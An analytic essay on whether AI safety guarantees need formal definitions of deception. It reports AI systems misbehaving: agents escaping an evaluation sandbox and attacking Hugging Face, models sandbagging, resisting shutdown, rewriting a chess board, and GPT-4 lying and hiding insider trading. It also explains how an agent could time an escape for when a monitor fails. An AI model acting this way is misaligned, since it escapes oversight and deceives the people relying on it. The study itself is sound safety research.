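The model did far better when it knew the rule. Part of the gain probably came from a hint, since the model could tell roughly where to look from the rule that a bug violated. The arguments were also informal, and no proof checker had examined them. Even so, the model could reason well about whether code followed a rule and was much worse at working out what the rule should be. It also had the source code, which is far more helpful for inferring a rule than a model's weights would be to someone trying to infer a rule about honesty.

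AI can also write specifications, but a proof checker can't verify that they mean what people intended. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from *FaithformBench*, a 2026 paper by Cornish and colleagues. The researchers asked an AI tool to translate a deliberately false step into the formal language Lean: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45). The tool's version required x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from a condition that never holds, so the false step became provable. Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study in which an AI agent's formal statements compiled 89.5% of the time but had the intended meaning only 60.5% of the time.

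A specification for honesty could also fail without anyone noticing. If the world model contained no user who could form a false belief, every chatbot would satisfy "no user ever forms a false belief because of a reply".

Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* reports that Swarat Chaudhuri of Google DeepMind wants to avoid having AI write both the goals and the proofs, which he compares to taking an exam you wrote yourself. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, similarly warn that AI-written specifications can give developers a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia. Human review makes sense for Signal, where experts already agree on what the protocol should do.

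Cryptography is unusually well suited to verification because a specification often exists before the work starts. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes turning an algorithm from a published standard into a formal specification and then checking the code against it. The system in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) verified an encryption library against the public standard RFC 8439, and it also took trusted axioms and descriptions of each function's intended behavior as inputs. There is no published standard for an honest conversation. The people who most want proofs about AI also seem to have started with the easier case, since Tegmark has presented a Beneficial AI Foundation project to verify a cryptographic library that Signal uses.

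Some bugs lie outside both the code and its specification. *who watches the watchers* describes how fuzzing a verified version of the compression program zlib revealed a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the underlying software that Lean programs need to run. Will Wilson, head of the testing company Antithesis, said his company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more defects with its own tests, according to Inc. Russia. Wilson sells testing, but cases like these are a good reason to keep testing verified software.

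### The escape of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cyber tasks escaped their test environment through a software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

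The test failed to prevent the agents from reaching outside computers or communicating with each other. Engineers can state both restrictions in terms of network connections and shared files, without defining a goal. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. That is useful to know for training the next model, but enforcing those restrictions would have stopped the agents regardless of their goal.

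This is the best recent evidence against claim (b). One of the most serious failures of the year involved AI agents acting together against their developer's wishes, and a guarantee against that failure did not require a definition of agency.

The proofs available in 2026 might not have prevented the escape. Anthropic's proofs cover single-threaded programs, while a test environment for more than a thousand agents runs many programs at once. A program can also exit normally, with no memory error, after granting a connection it should have refused. A useful test environment usually needs some connection to the outside, if only to fetch software or record results. Whoever writes the specification then has to decide which requests are acceptable, and an agent can look for a harmful use of an acceptable request.

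A proof that the wall holds for every input has an advantage over layers of tested defences because it doesn't rely on failures being independent, although it does rely on the model of the computer. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a standard calculation for redundant parts. If each of two parts fails at most once in n cases, and the failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² cases. A wall and a monitor that each fail once in 1,000 attempts would then allow one escape in a million. But an agent that is looking for a way out may choose a moment when the monitor will also fail. The failures then aren't independent, and the true rate could be anywhere up to one in 1,000.

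### Is this AI safety?

In his exchange with Ammann and others, Hatfield-Dodds dismissed better software security as "not really an AI safety agenda", though he later added that it can be part of one. The July escape weakens his dismissal, since a failure of ordinary isolation allowed an AI system to attack a real company. Other commenters in the exchange argued that security also matters because a hostile state could steal a copy of even a trustworthy, very powerful AI and use it for something else. They thought the leading laboratories were nowhere near able to prevent this. A proof that nobody can copy the weights from a server would help whether or not the model was honest.

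His complaint about the mismatch between where guarantees are feasible and where advocates say they are needed still stands. He also said he would love to see a demonstration project and perhaps lose his bet. The proofs from 2026 show that AI can verify important software at a scale few people expected to be practical, but they probably aren't what he had in mind, because none of them shows that an AI system acting in the world is safe. FlashProve comes closest, but it proves only where a reply came from, not anything about its content.

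A broader difficulty is that actions the specification permits can still cause harm. The firm's owner has a proof that no payment leaves without her signature. The agent falsely tells her that a supplier has changed its bank details, and she believes it and signs. The money goes to a stranger, though the property she asked for still holds. P and H overlap after all, because P includes every payment she signs, even by mistake.

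She can narrow the gap without defining deception. A small verified program could show her the payee and amount next to the bank details from previous payments. A stricter rule could limit payments to accounts she has confirmed by phone. Each change replaces something the agent tells her with something trusted software shows her or she checks herself. This is the same approach as having a separate program run the coding agent's tests.

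This works as long as her decision depends on facts she can get elsewhere. If she asks the agent whether to expand the business, she needs its advice, and no display can replace that. A developer could restrict the agent to a list of approved answers, but then she would have little reason to ask it. The same is true of a chatbot that discusses a user's illness or helps a minister understand a treaty. Metz makes a related point about conventional software in *Cyber Defence*, that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once real people start using an application. With an adviser, that includes what happens when people believe its advice.

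Claim (b) is therefore false for many of the most useful guarantees, including those against escape, theft and unauthorised payments. It is much closer to true for assistants that mainly give advice. A developer who wants to guarantee that such an assistant doesn't mislead its users, while still letting it talk freely, needs to specify what counts as misleading.

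## Whether findings based on loose definitions can be trusted

Nobody can yet write that specification for free conversation, so developers have to use experiments and tests to find out whether an assistant misleads people. Most of these use working or operational definitions. The usual problem with a loose definition is that readers take a result to be about something the researchers didn't measure. A formal definition would occasionally have prevented this, but a clearer rule for counting cases or a better control would usually have been enough.

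### Deception detectors

A deception detector would read a network's internal activity and flag replies in which the model is deceiving someone. This could catch a model that behaves well whenever it thinks someone is watching. The simplest version is a linear probe, a small classifier trained on this activity. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive replies in concealment scenarios and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

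It is hard to know what such a probe has found. Words like "believes" and "intends" describe a system as if it had a mind, but a network's mechanisms are arithmetic on large lists of numbers, and nobody has a general method for matching the two. In simple cases, researchers can match them. Some models have a pattern of activity that reliably triggers a refusal, so researchers can measure that pattern instead of saying that the model "has decided to refuse". An intention to deceive could be spread across much more of the network, or match no distinct pattern. A chess program that searches through possible moves "knows" that one move is better than another, but this knowledge comes from the whole search, and no single part of the program contains it. Researchers could therefore understand a great deal about a network without knowing whether it intends to deceive anyone.

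One of the better arguments for definitional work is that it gives researchers something to look for. Thormann's definition, for example, describes the role that a belief or desire has to play in causing behaviour, though it doesn't specify where to look for it. Another approach is to split strategic deception into abilities that are easier to study, such as modelling what a user believes or hiding one's reasoning. Working definitions are probably good enough for that, but an honest teacher also models what a pupil believes, so detecting this ability is not the same as detecting deception.

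Researchers also need labelled examples to test a detector, and Smith and Chughtai argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A false statement may be a mistake, so researchers can label it as strategic deception only if they know what the model believed, which is what the detector was supposed to reveal. If they instruct a model to lie, they know which replies are lies, but a probe trained on those replies may detect only that the model is following an instruction to lie.

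The definition of deception used to label transcripts can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive under a narrow definition that covers only planned deception, and 80, including those 20, are deceptive under a broad definition that also covers unplanned deception. Detector A flags 70 transcripts, of which 18 are deceptive under the narrow definition and 60 under the broad one. Detector B flags 25, of which 19 are deceptive under the narrow definition and 20 under the broad one. Under the narrow definition, B has higher precision (the share of flagged transcripts that are deceptive), at 76% against 26%, and higher recall (the share of deceptive transcripts that are flagged), at 95% against 90%. Under the broad definition, A has higher precision, at 86% against 80%, and higher recall, at 75% against 25%.

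| | Precision, narrow | Recall, narrow | Precision, broad | Recall, broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 26% | 90% | 86% | 75% |
| Detector B | 76% | 95% | 80% | 25% |

B is better on both measures under the narrow definition, and A is better on both under the broad one. Two teams could run A on the same transcripts, get the same output, and report precisions of 86% and 26% because they used different definitions.

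Fewer replies also count as deceptive under a narrow definition, which lowers a detector's precision even if its error rates stay the same. If a probe caught 95% of deceptive replies and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones, its precision would be about 89% if 80 in 1,000 replies were deceptive, 66% if 20 were, and 9% if one was.

A formal definition wouldn't settle which detector is better, because a developer would still have to choose between the narrow concept and the broad one. Researchers can prevent the confusion just by publishing their labelling rule and how often deception occurred under it. The lack of labels for planned deception is a more serious problem, and a formal definition wouldn't supply them.

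### Claims about scheming

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee, Washoe, became famous for signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, whose longest "sentence" was 16 signs asking for an orange. Terrace found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs.

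Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, think scheming may be possible and want better evidence about it. They accept the usual definition of scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, but argue that the field has no clear theory of what would count as evidence of it. The examples they give have different flaws and so need different remedies.

Apollo Research used the story of GPT-4 lying to a TaskRabbit worker to illustrate strategic deception. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web on the model's behalf. The prompts and transcript are not public, so readers can't tell how much the researcher encouraged the lie. Publishing the transcript and a count of how often the model lied in similar runs would help, but a better definition would not.

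A study of models playing chess against a strong program defined hacking too loosely. The researchers reported that some models "hack" the game, but they counted unexpected moves as hacks because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. Such moves may simply be bad. Summerfield and colleagues accept the claim for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board position in 74% of games, compared with 8% for DeepSeek R1. Counting only attempts to rewrite the board would have been a better rule, and it requires no guess about intent.

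In another study, researchers showed models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation. The models did better than chance, and the researchers concluded that models often know when someone is evaluating them. Summerfield and colleagues object that an image classifier can tell indoor from outdoor photographs without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. The result is interesting, but the researchers could have described it accurately by saying that models can recognise transcripts of evaluations.

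Other studies lacked a control. In a well-known paper on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics, and the models did. This is consistent with the more ordinary explanation that models follow instructions. Similarly, some models kept working after researchers told them both to finish a task at all costs and to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest giving a model equally contradictory instructions about which of two desserts to recommend. If the model is just as inconsistent, the original result may have little to do with avoiding shutdown.

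A formal definition could have suggested a control missing from a study of sandbagging. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, a system intends to influence a decision only if it would have acted differently had the decision been certain anyway. In the sandbagging study, which was separate from theirs, researchers told a model that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right, and it did worse than without the warning. The researchers could add a version in which they tell the model that the deployment decision is already final. If the model believes them and had been underperforming in order to be deployed, it should then answer normally. But many psychologists would think of this control without any mathematics.

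This criticism has limits. A single clear case is enough to show that something can happen, and a study of simulated insider trading claimed no more than that. Summerfield and colleagues also compare a model in a fictional scenario to an actor playing a gangster, from whose performance we learn little about how he behaves off stage. The comparison is a good reason not to predict a model's everyday behaviour from one contrived story, but it is less reassuring when an agent has access to real email, because it can send a real threat while playing a blackmailer.

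Some of the evidence has also improved since 2025. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody had written a story to lead them into it, and METR counted how many took part, so the objections about contrived scenarios and anecdotes don't apply. The warning about mental language still applies to METR's view that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, because that is an interpretation of their motives.

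Researchers can sometimes leave motives out of their definitions. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026), a study of whether agents stay within their assigned task, defines "curiosity" as opening a file in the task folder that the assignment didn't require, and "probing" as acting outside the folder, for example by looking in other directories or trying restricted actions. A program applied these rules to every command, and a language model rated each task independently. The program and the model agreed on 98.9% of tasks for curiosity and 98.4% for probing. A human reviewer agreed with the program on all 50 tasks in a random sample.

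High agreement shows that the rules are clear, but not that "curiosity" is the right word for opening an unnecessary file, since an agent might open one by mistake. The choice of word matters little as long as the conclusions are about files and folders. A developer who wants to stop agents from leaving the task folder can act on the result without knowing why they leave.

### Wording and evidence in a safety case

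Unclear terms can do more damage in a safety case, because people may rely on it to decide whether to deploy a system. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. According to the argument, a misaligned AI would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning some knowledge of its own circumstances and how to use that knowledge. Tests suggested that the model did not meet these requirements.

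Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months examining this argument. They praised DeepMind for publishing it and for being unusually explicit about its structure. Several of their objections concern wording:

- *Severe harm.* The safety case doesn't define it. Another DeepMind paper describes it as harm serious enough to "significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society.
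- *The main claim.* A diagram states that the model "could not" cause severe harm even if misaligned. The abstract has "almost certainly incapable", and much of the text covers only harm through scheming.
- *Internal deployment.* This could mean use within Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
- *The AI model.* It is unclear whether this means the language model alone or also the tools, memory and other software around it.

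The missing definition of severe harm affects whether the argument succeeds. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold of roughly $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They then offered two incidents that involved no stealth as counterexamples to the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

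The CrowdStrike outage meets the reviewers' threshold, but it is doubtful that it significantly harmed humanity, so DeepMind could reply that it isn't a counterexample. Knight Capital's losses don't reach the reviewers' threshold. People could agree on all the facts and still argue about these cases indefinitely.

DeepMind could fix the wording with operational definitions and would not need formal ones. It could set a threshold in money and casualties, list the teams that would use the model, and state which software the claim covers.

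The safety case's other defects concern the evidence, so defining stealth mathematically wouldn't fix them. Barrett and colleagues judged that the tests only weakly supported the claim that the model lacks the kind of stealth that matters in deployment. The tests were narrow, and nobody had shown that the model wasn't sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The safety case also assumed that ordinary oversight stops nearly all humans from causing severe harm, with little evidence beyond an analogy between AI systems and employees.

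In one place, loose wording makes the case's evidence harder to assess. The case relies on tests that stand in for "top human-level stealth" but doesn't define that term precisely, so a reviewer can't properly judge how well the tests represent it. A clearer term would make the weakness of the evidence easier to see, but it would not make the evidence stronger.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find a related fault in a published outline of a safety case about cyberattacks. The outline supports the claim that a system poses "no risk" of a novel cyberattack with evidence, but gives no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. A finite set of tests also cannot establish that there is "no risk".

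### What a clean test can establish

If a system passes all n independent tests, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. A system that fails each test with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all n, and when p is 3/n, that chance is about e⁻³, or 5%. The rule is why the self-driving car needed three million clean miles.

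In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the rule to tests of language models. If a model gives no harmful reply to 520 prompts, the tester can be 95% confident that its rate of harmful replies is below 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the bound falls to 0.14%.

The rule of three requires a way to decide whether each reply is a failure, and any consistent operational definition works. But the bound covers only what that definition counts. A perfect score on the MASK benchmark, for example, would not bound the rate of lies of omission. If a scorer independently misses half of the failures, n tests with no detected failures show only that the true rate is below about 6/n.

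Testers also have to decide what counts as one test. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. If a prompt counted whenever at least one of its responses was harmful, there could have been from 4 to 20 harmful responses. Users would care about the share of responses that are harmful, which nobody can calculate from the published numbers, though the model card could have made it clear with one more sentence.

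Similar tests provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If a benchmark consists of groups of 25 similar prompts, and results within each group have a correlation of just 0.1, then 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones.

The rarer a failure is, the weaker the evidence from a test run without one. Kaur compares two possible failure rates, one half the other. If the rates are one in 100 and one in 200, a run of 520 prompts with no failures shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If they are one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, the factor is only 1.3. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520. For a failure that happens once in 100,000 prompts, a tester would need about 300,000 prompts to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%.

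Testers therefore have a practical reason to choose a broader definition. A scorer that also counts borderline replies finds more failures, so a test of reasonable size may be enough to tell a better model from a worse one. Someone worried about rare, serious deception might count all misleading reports, as long as serious deception and misleading reports overall tend to rise and fall together.

A skilled attacker can also provide much more information than a fixed list of prompts. In Kaur's invented example, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine, as much as about 4,400 fixed prompts do when they are used to distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. To find out how often the campaign succeeds against unsafe models, testers need a model they know to be unsafe, such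 as one with planted flaws.

Even a large, well-scored test does not by itself show how a model will behave under different conditions. Kaur points out that a kind of prompt can be almost absent from the test but very common in use, so a model that fails only on those prompts will probably pass the test and then fail constantly in use. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that alignment tests can establish limits on a model's behaviour only under the conditions the testers tried.

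The limited length of tests causes a similar problem. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains that no finite list of passed tests proves that a system never escapes, although one escape disproves it. Testers can only check whether a system escapes within a fixed number of steps. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) describes a program that counts down from a number d and performs a forbidden operation at step 2d + 3. If the test lasts 1,000 steps, the program with d = 499 passes, then performs the operation at step 1,001. A proof could cover every step, and it would need a formal definition of the forbidden operation but not of deception.

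Claims about deception itself are harder to support. Seth and Sankarapu think behavioural tests can put limits on bias or show that a model has some capability, but cannot show that it has no hidden objective. A model that hides an objective throughout an evaluation produces the same results as a model that never had one. They argue that AI laws and frameworks increasingly demand evidence for claims such as the absence of hidden objectives. Behavioural tests can still find deception, as OpenAI's did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

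Seth and Sankarapu propose a pilot scheme that would add evidence from inside the model. A developer would claim that its model reliably behaves a certain way in a stated context, such as refusing to help make biological weapons. Independent verifiers would then check a linear probe, disable components to see which ones the behaviour depends on, and compare the model before and after safety training. Agreement between the three checks would be more convincing than any one of them, since a probe can give consistent results without identifying what causes the behaviour.

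However, the scheme accepts only claims that a verifier can check on a set of test cases. A claim that a model refuses a certain request qualifies, but a claim that it "has no hidden objective" must first be defined in observable terms. Verifiers would also test a probe on labelled examples of concealment. The probe must score at least 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means it perfectly separates examples with concealment from those without. If the examples were all lies that researchers had told the model to tell, a probe could pass and still miss a model that lies without being told to.

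## What past definitional work has delivered

Anyone who wants stronger evidence about hidden objectives could try to define "hidden objective" or "deception" formally and build better methods on the result. Earlier formal definitions, inside and outside AI safety, give some idea of what that effort might produce. A definition can pay off in at least four ways:

- Other people prove theorems that rely on it.
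- People measure a quantity that it introduced.
- It leads to a prediction, and somebody tests it.
- Somebody makes a different decision because of it.

Citation counts are a poor substitute, because a paper can cite a definition in its introduction and never use it.

### Semantic security

Cryptography has the best record. Rogaway recounts in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (2004) that until 1982 cryptographers had only schemes and attacks, and trusted a scheme mainly because clever people had failed to break it. Then Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali defined what encryption is supposed to achieve. Encryption meets their definition, called semantic security, if seeing an encrypted message gives an attacker with realistic computing power almost no help in learning anything about the original.

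An equivalent version of the definition is a game in which the attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, picked by a coin flip, and guesses which it was. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than chance. A consequence that wasn't obvious in advance is that secure public-key encryption has to be random, so that the same message looks different each time. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public-key scheme, so if the scheme always turned "yes" into the same string, an attacker could encrypt "yes" and "no", compare the results with what arrived, and win every time.

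Goldwasser and Micali also gave a scheme and proved that anyone who could win the game against it could solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard. Thousands of papers have since followed this pattern, and Rogaway estimated in 2004 that such papers made up about half of the papers at the top cryptography conferences. The game also let cryptographers calculate the attacker's "advantage" over guessing. The work influenced practical tools such as HMAC, which web browsers use to check that nobody has altered a message.

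The definitions also helped people find attacks. Engineers had long known how to keep a message secret and how to show that it was authentic, and they assumed that combining the two methods would achieve both goals. Nobody defined the combined goal until about 2000, and some combinations then turned out to fail. Soon afterwards the US National Security Agency released an efficient scheme for doing both. Rogaway broke it in less than a day, as did another team. He credits the definition, saying that anyone who understood it could see that the scheme wouldn't work. He helped develop the definition, so he isn't a neutral judge of how much it helped.

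The blog post *Psst---It's The Definition* argues that Goldwasser and Micali won their Turing Award mostly for creating the "right" definition, rather than for a deep theorem. It adds that the definition needed more work after their first paper. Rogaway found that his own definitions also needed more work, and he suspects that most complicated definitions contain mistakes at first.

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes are the best-known critics of this tradition. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to security and leads to confusing papers. Their survey *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019) collects dozens of cases in which something went wrong.

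When two Bluetooth devices pair, they agree on a secret key, and each shows a six-digit number so the owner can check that they match. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published a rigorous proof that this method was secure. Nine years later, two researchers found an attack that worked on every implementation. Each device sends the other a pair of coordinates, but the six-digit number depended only on the first. An intruder could replace the second with zero without changing the displayed numbers, and a quarter of the time both devices then ended up with a key of zero. Lindell's proof had treated each pair of coordinates as a single object and assumed that the check used all of it.

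The encryption protocol that protects web traffic went through a longer version of this. A 2001 proof left out padding, the filler that brings a message up to a fixed length. In 2003, researchers showed how to recover parts of messages by sending altered versions and timing each rejection to tell whether bad padding had caused it. In 2006, the designers removed most of the timing difference and judged the rest too small to exploit. A new proof in 2011 assumed that errors never reveal their cause, but in 2013 researchers found an attack that used the remaining timing difference.

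A proof can also be correct but guarantee almost nothing. Security proofs usually show that breaking a scheme is at most some factor easier than solving a hard problem. For one important proof in lattice-based cryptography, with reasonable settings, that factor is 2⁵⁰⁴. With a factor that large, the proof doesn't rule out an attack that takes a second, even if the hard problem would take longer than the age of the universe to solve.

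Koblitz and Menezes credit proofs with ruling out whole categories of attack and say they oppose only the "misleading hype" around them. That seems right, because in the Bluetooth and web cases cryptographers could identify exactly which assumption had failed and then change the protocol or the model. But the examples are also a warning for anyone who hopes to prove things about deception. Experts knew that timing mattered in the web protocol and still underestimated how much a tiny difference could reveal, and a person's beliefs are much harder to model than timing.

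### Differential privacy

Statistical agencies want to publish facts about a population without revealing facts about individuals. In 2006, Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith proposed a definition of what it means to succeed. Let M be a procedure that adds random noise to statistics before publishing them. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

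Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

So no result can be much more likely with one version of a person's record than with another. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that Ana has a certain disease, or odds of 1 to 9. If ε is 0.5, the published statistics can multiply those odds by at most exp(0.5), or about 1.65. The attacker's estimate can therefore rise to at most about 15%, even if the attacker already knows everyone else's records and has unlimited computing power.

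This definition has produced all four returns. People have proved many theorems about it, and they calculate and argue over the value of ε. The research behind it also led to a prediction. Irit Dinur and Nissim proved in 2003 that answering too many questions about a database too accurately lets someone rebuild most of it. The US Census Bureau tried this on its own 2010 census tables and reconstructed individual records. It then used differential privacy for the 2020 census, including the counts that states use to redraw electoral districts.

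After users of the data complained that too much noise would make the figures useless, the bureau settled on an ε of 17.14 for the redistricting tables about people. Since exp(17.14) is about 28 million, the guarantee lets an attacker's odds grow by that factor in the worst case (and the bureau's version of the definition also allows a tiny chance of exceeding the limit). This formal guarantee is very weak, though most people's actual protection is probably much better. The definition could not determine how much accuracy to give up for privacy, but it let outsiders see the choice as a number and object to it, which older methods of disguising data rarely allowed.

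### Certified robustness

Changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice can make an image classifier call a panda a gibbon. Researchers gave "robust" a precise definition. A classifier is robust at an image, within radius r, if it gives the same label to every image within distance r. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values.

In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that a simple method can guarantee that small changes to an image won't change its label. The method adds random noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label gets at least a share p of the votes over all possible noise, the label is guaranteed to stay the same within radius σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function.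 With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their classifier was correct and certified to a radius of 0.5 for 49% of test images.

That radius is small. A typical ImageNet input has 150,528 colour values, each between 0 and 1. An attacker who spreads a change of size 0.5 evenly over all of them can alter each by about 0.0013, or a third of one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Turning the photograph by a few degrees, adding fog or putting a sticker on the object usually changes the input by far more. People who wanted a robust classifier wanted it to avoid mistakes a person would find absurd, and the certificate covers only a tiny part of that goal.

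The formal definition of robustness still has some value, because a certified defence can't be broken within its certified radius. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner wholly or partly broke seven of nine recently published defences that had no such proofs. The definition has produced theorems and a widely reported quantity, but it is hard to find an important product that a company released or withheld because of a certified radius. Definitions of fairness ran into a related problem. Researchers proved that when groups have different underlying rates, a risk score generally can't satisfy several reasonable definitions at once, so someone still has to choose between them.

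### What the successes had in common

Rogaway (2012), in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, suspects that definitions could change other fields as they changed cryptography. Whether they could do so for deception depends partly on whether deception resembles the earlier problems.

| Property | What it restricts | What the attacker may do | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic security | One encryption scheme | Choose two messages and see one of them encrypted | The attacker guesses which one noticeably more often than chance |
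| Differential privacy | One procedure for publishing statistics | Know every record but one | The results shift the odds about the last record by more than exp(ε) |
| Certified robustness | One classifier at one image | Change the image by up to a set distance | The label changes |
| Not deceiving users | Everything a chatbot might write to anybody | Unclear, since the model itself may be the attacker | A user comes to hold a false belief that the model aimed at |

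In the first three rows, the definition restricts a mechanism with a limited job, and a computer could judge a round of the game. The definitions don't mention anybody's intentions. Semantic security covers every efficient attacker, so cryptographers never have to work out what a particular attacker believes or wants. Definitions of deception have to include mental states, or a stand-in for them, because they are part of what makes an act deceptive. Definitions of agency have the same difficulty because they describe goals. The history of cryptography is therefore good evidence for defining things precisely, but also for choosing properties that don't involve psychology.

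Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) tried to apply the approach directly to AI in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. They treat an AI system as two procedures, one that learns a model from data and one that answers prompts. A rule φ takes a prompt, its context and the reply, and returns 1 if the reply is correct, useful and harmless, and 0 otherwise. A system is p-complete if its replies satisfy φ with probability at least p when nobody attacks it. In the security game, an attacker with stated powers, such as seeing the model or adding to its training data, tries to get a reply that violates φ. The attacker's advantage is the chance of success minus (1 − p). If a system fails 5% of the time without an attack and an attacker can make it fail 25% of the time, the advantage is 0.20.

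This is a sensible way to compare defences, and it separates ordinary unreliability from vulnerability to attack. But Villa and colleagues state that φ is "not implementable", and that nobody can define correctness or usefulness algorithmically for a general-purpose system. The referee in the encryption game only checks whether the guess matches the coin flip, whereas the referee here needs the judgement that the definition was supposed to provide. A rule against deception would be one part of φ, and the framework doesn't help with writing it.

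They also prove that a system can combine a part that proposes replies with a part that filters them. If the proposer is complete and the filter is secure, the combined system is both. Engineers could use this theorem to work on honesty separately from usefulness, but they would still need a filter that reliably recognises dishonest replies.

Another of their results shows how much can depend on how strict a definition is. An attacker picks a training set and two candidates for one last example, sees a model trained with one of them, and guesses which. Villa and colleagues prove that if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than chance, a classifier trained this way can't tell cats from dogs. Reversing the labels one picture at a time shows why. If no single reversal has a noticeable effect, then even reversing all of them has none, so a model trained on correct labels behaves like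 one trained on wrong labels. Differential privacy with a positive ε avoids this because it lets each example have a small but real effect. At ε = 0.1, changing one example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most exp(0.1), but changing 1,000 can change it by a factor of up to exp(100), so a model can learn a lot from the whole set while revealing little about any one picture.

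### Who has used the definition of deception

Some later work has used Ward and colleagues' definition, but mostly without its mathematics. Apollo Research adapted it, replacing the reference to intention with wording that was easier to apply. It also ran a well-known experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader, used an insider tip and then hid its real reasons from its manager. The researchers compared the model's reports with what it had done, and did not need the formal definition's test for intention.

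Neither the MASK benchmark nor the tests that counted against GPT-6.1 Astra uses a causal game, as their developers describe them. An English phrase spread to evaluations instead, and philosophers already had that phrase in some form.

Ward's definition of deception has had little demonstrated use so far. Sahbane and colleagues turned it into a check that kept simple agents honest during training. That tested the definition's usefulness, but not independently, since Ward was a co-author. There is little sign that other researchers have used it to prove theorems, that anyone routinely measures a quantity it introduced, or that it has changed a decision about a deployed model.

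The definition dates only from 2023, and cryptographers took about 18 years after Goldwasser and Micali's paper to define authenticated encryption. But that paper included a working scheme that met its definition, so others had something to improve. Nobody has a chatbot that provably meets Ward and colleagues' definition of honesty. Rogaway also advises looking for definitions where practitioners already have a problem that theorists have not yet studied. He began his work on distributing keys because engineers at IBM kept talking about a system whose purpose nobody could explain to him. Ward and colleagues began with a definition from philosophy, which may be part of the reason evaluators adopted their terms without their formulas.

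### The power-seeking theorems

Many people have argued informally that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to gain power, because power helps with most goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves a version of this for Markov decision processes, which are models made of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and rewards.

Turner and colleagues proved that agents that always pick the best outcome will tend to keep power if their environment has certain symmetries. Power here means, roughly, how much reward an agent could get on average over many possible goals. Suppose an agent can let someone switch it off, which leads to outcome A, or stay on and then choose between outcomes B and C. If the outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, B or C is best in four of the six possible orders, so the agent stays on in most of them. If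 staying on led to nine outcomes, it would stay on in 90% of the possible orders. Staying on gives the agent more power because it has more outcomes to choose from. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent can get 1/2 on average with one outcome available, 2/3 with two and 9/10 with nine.

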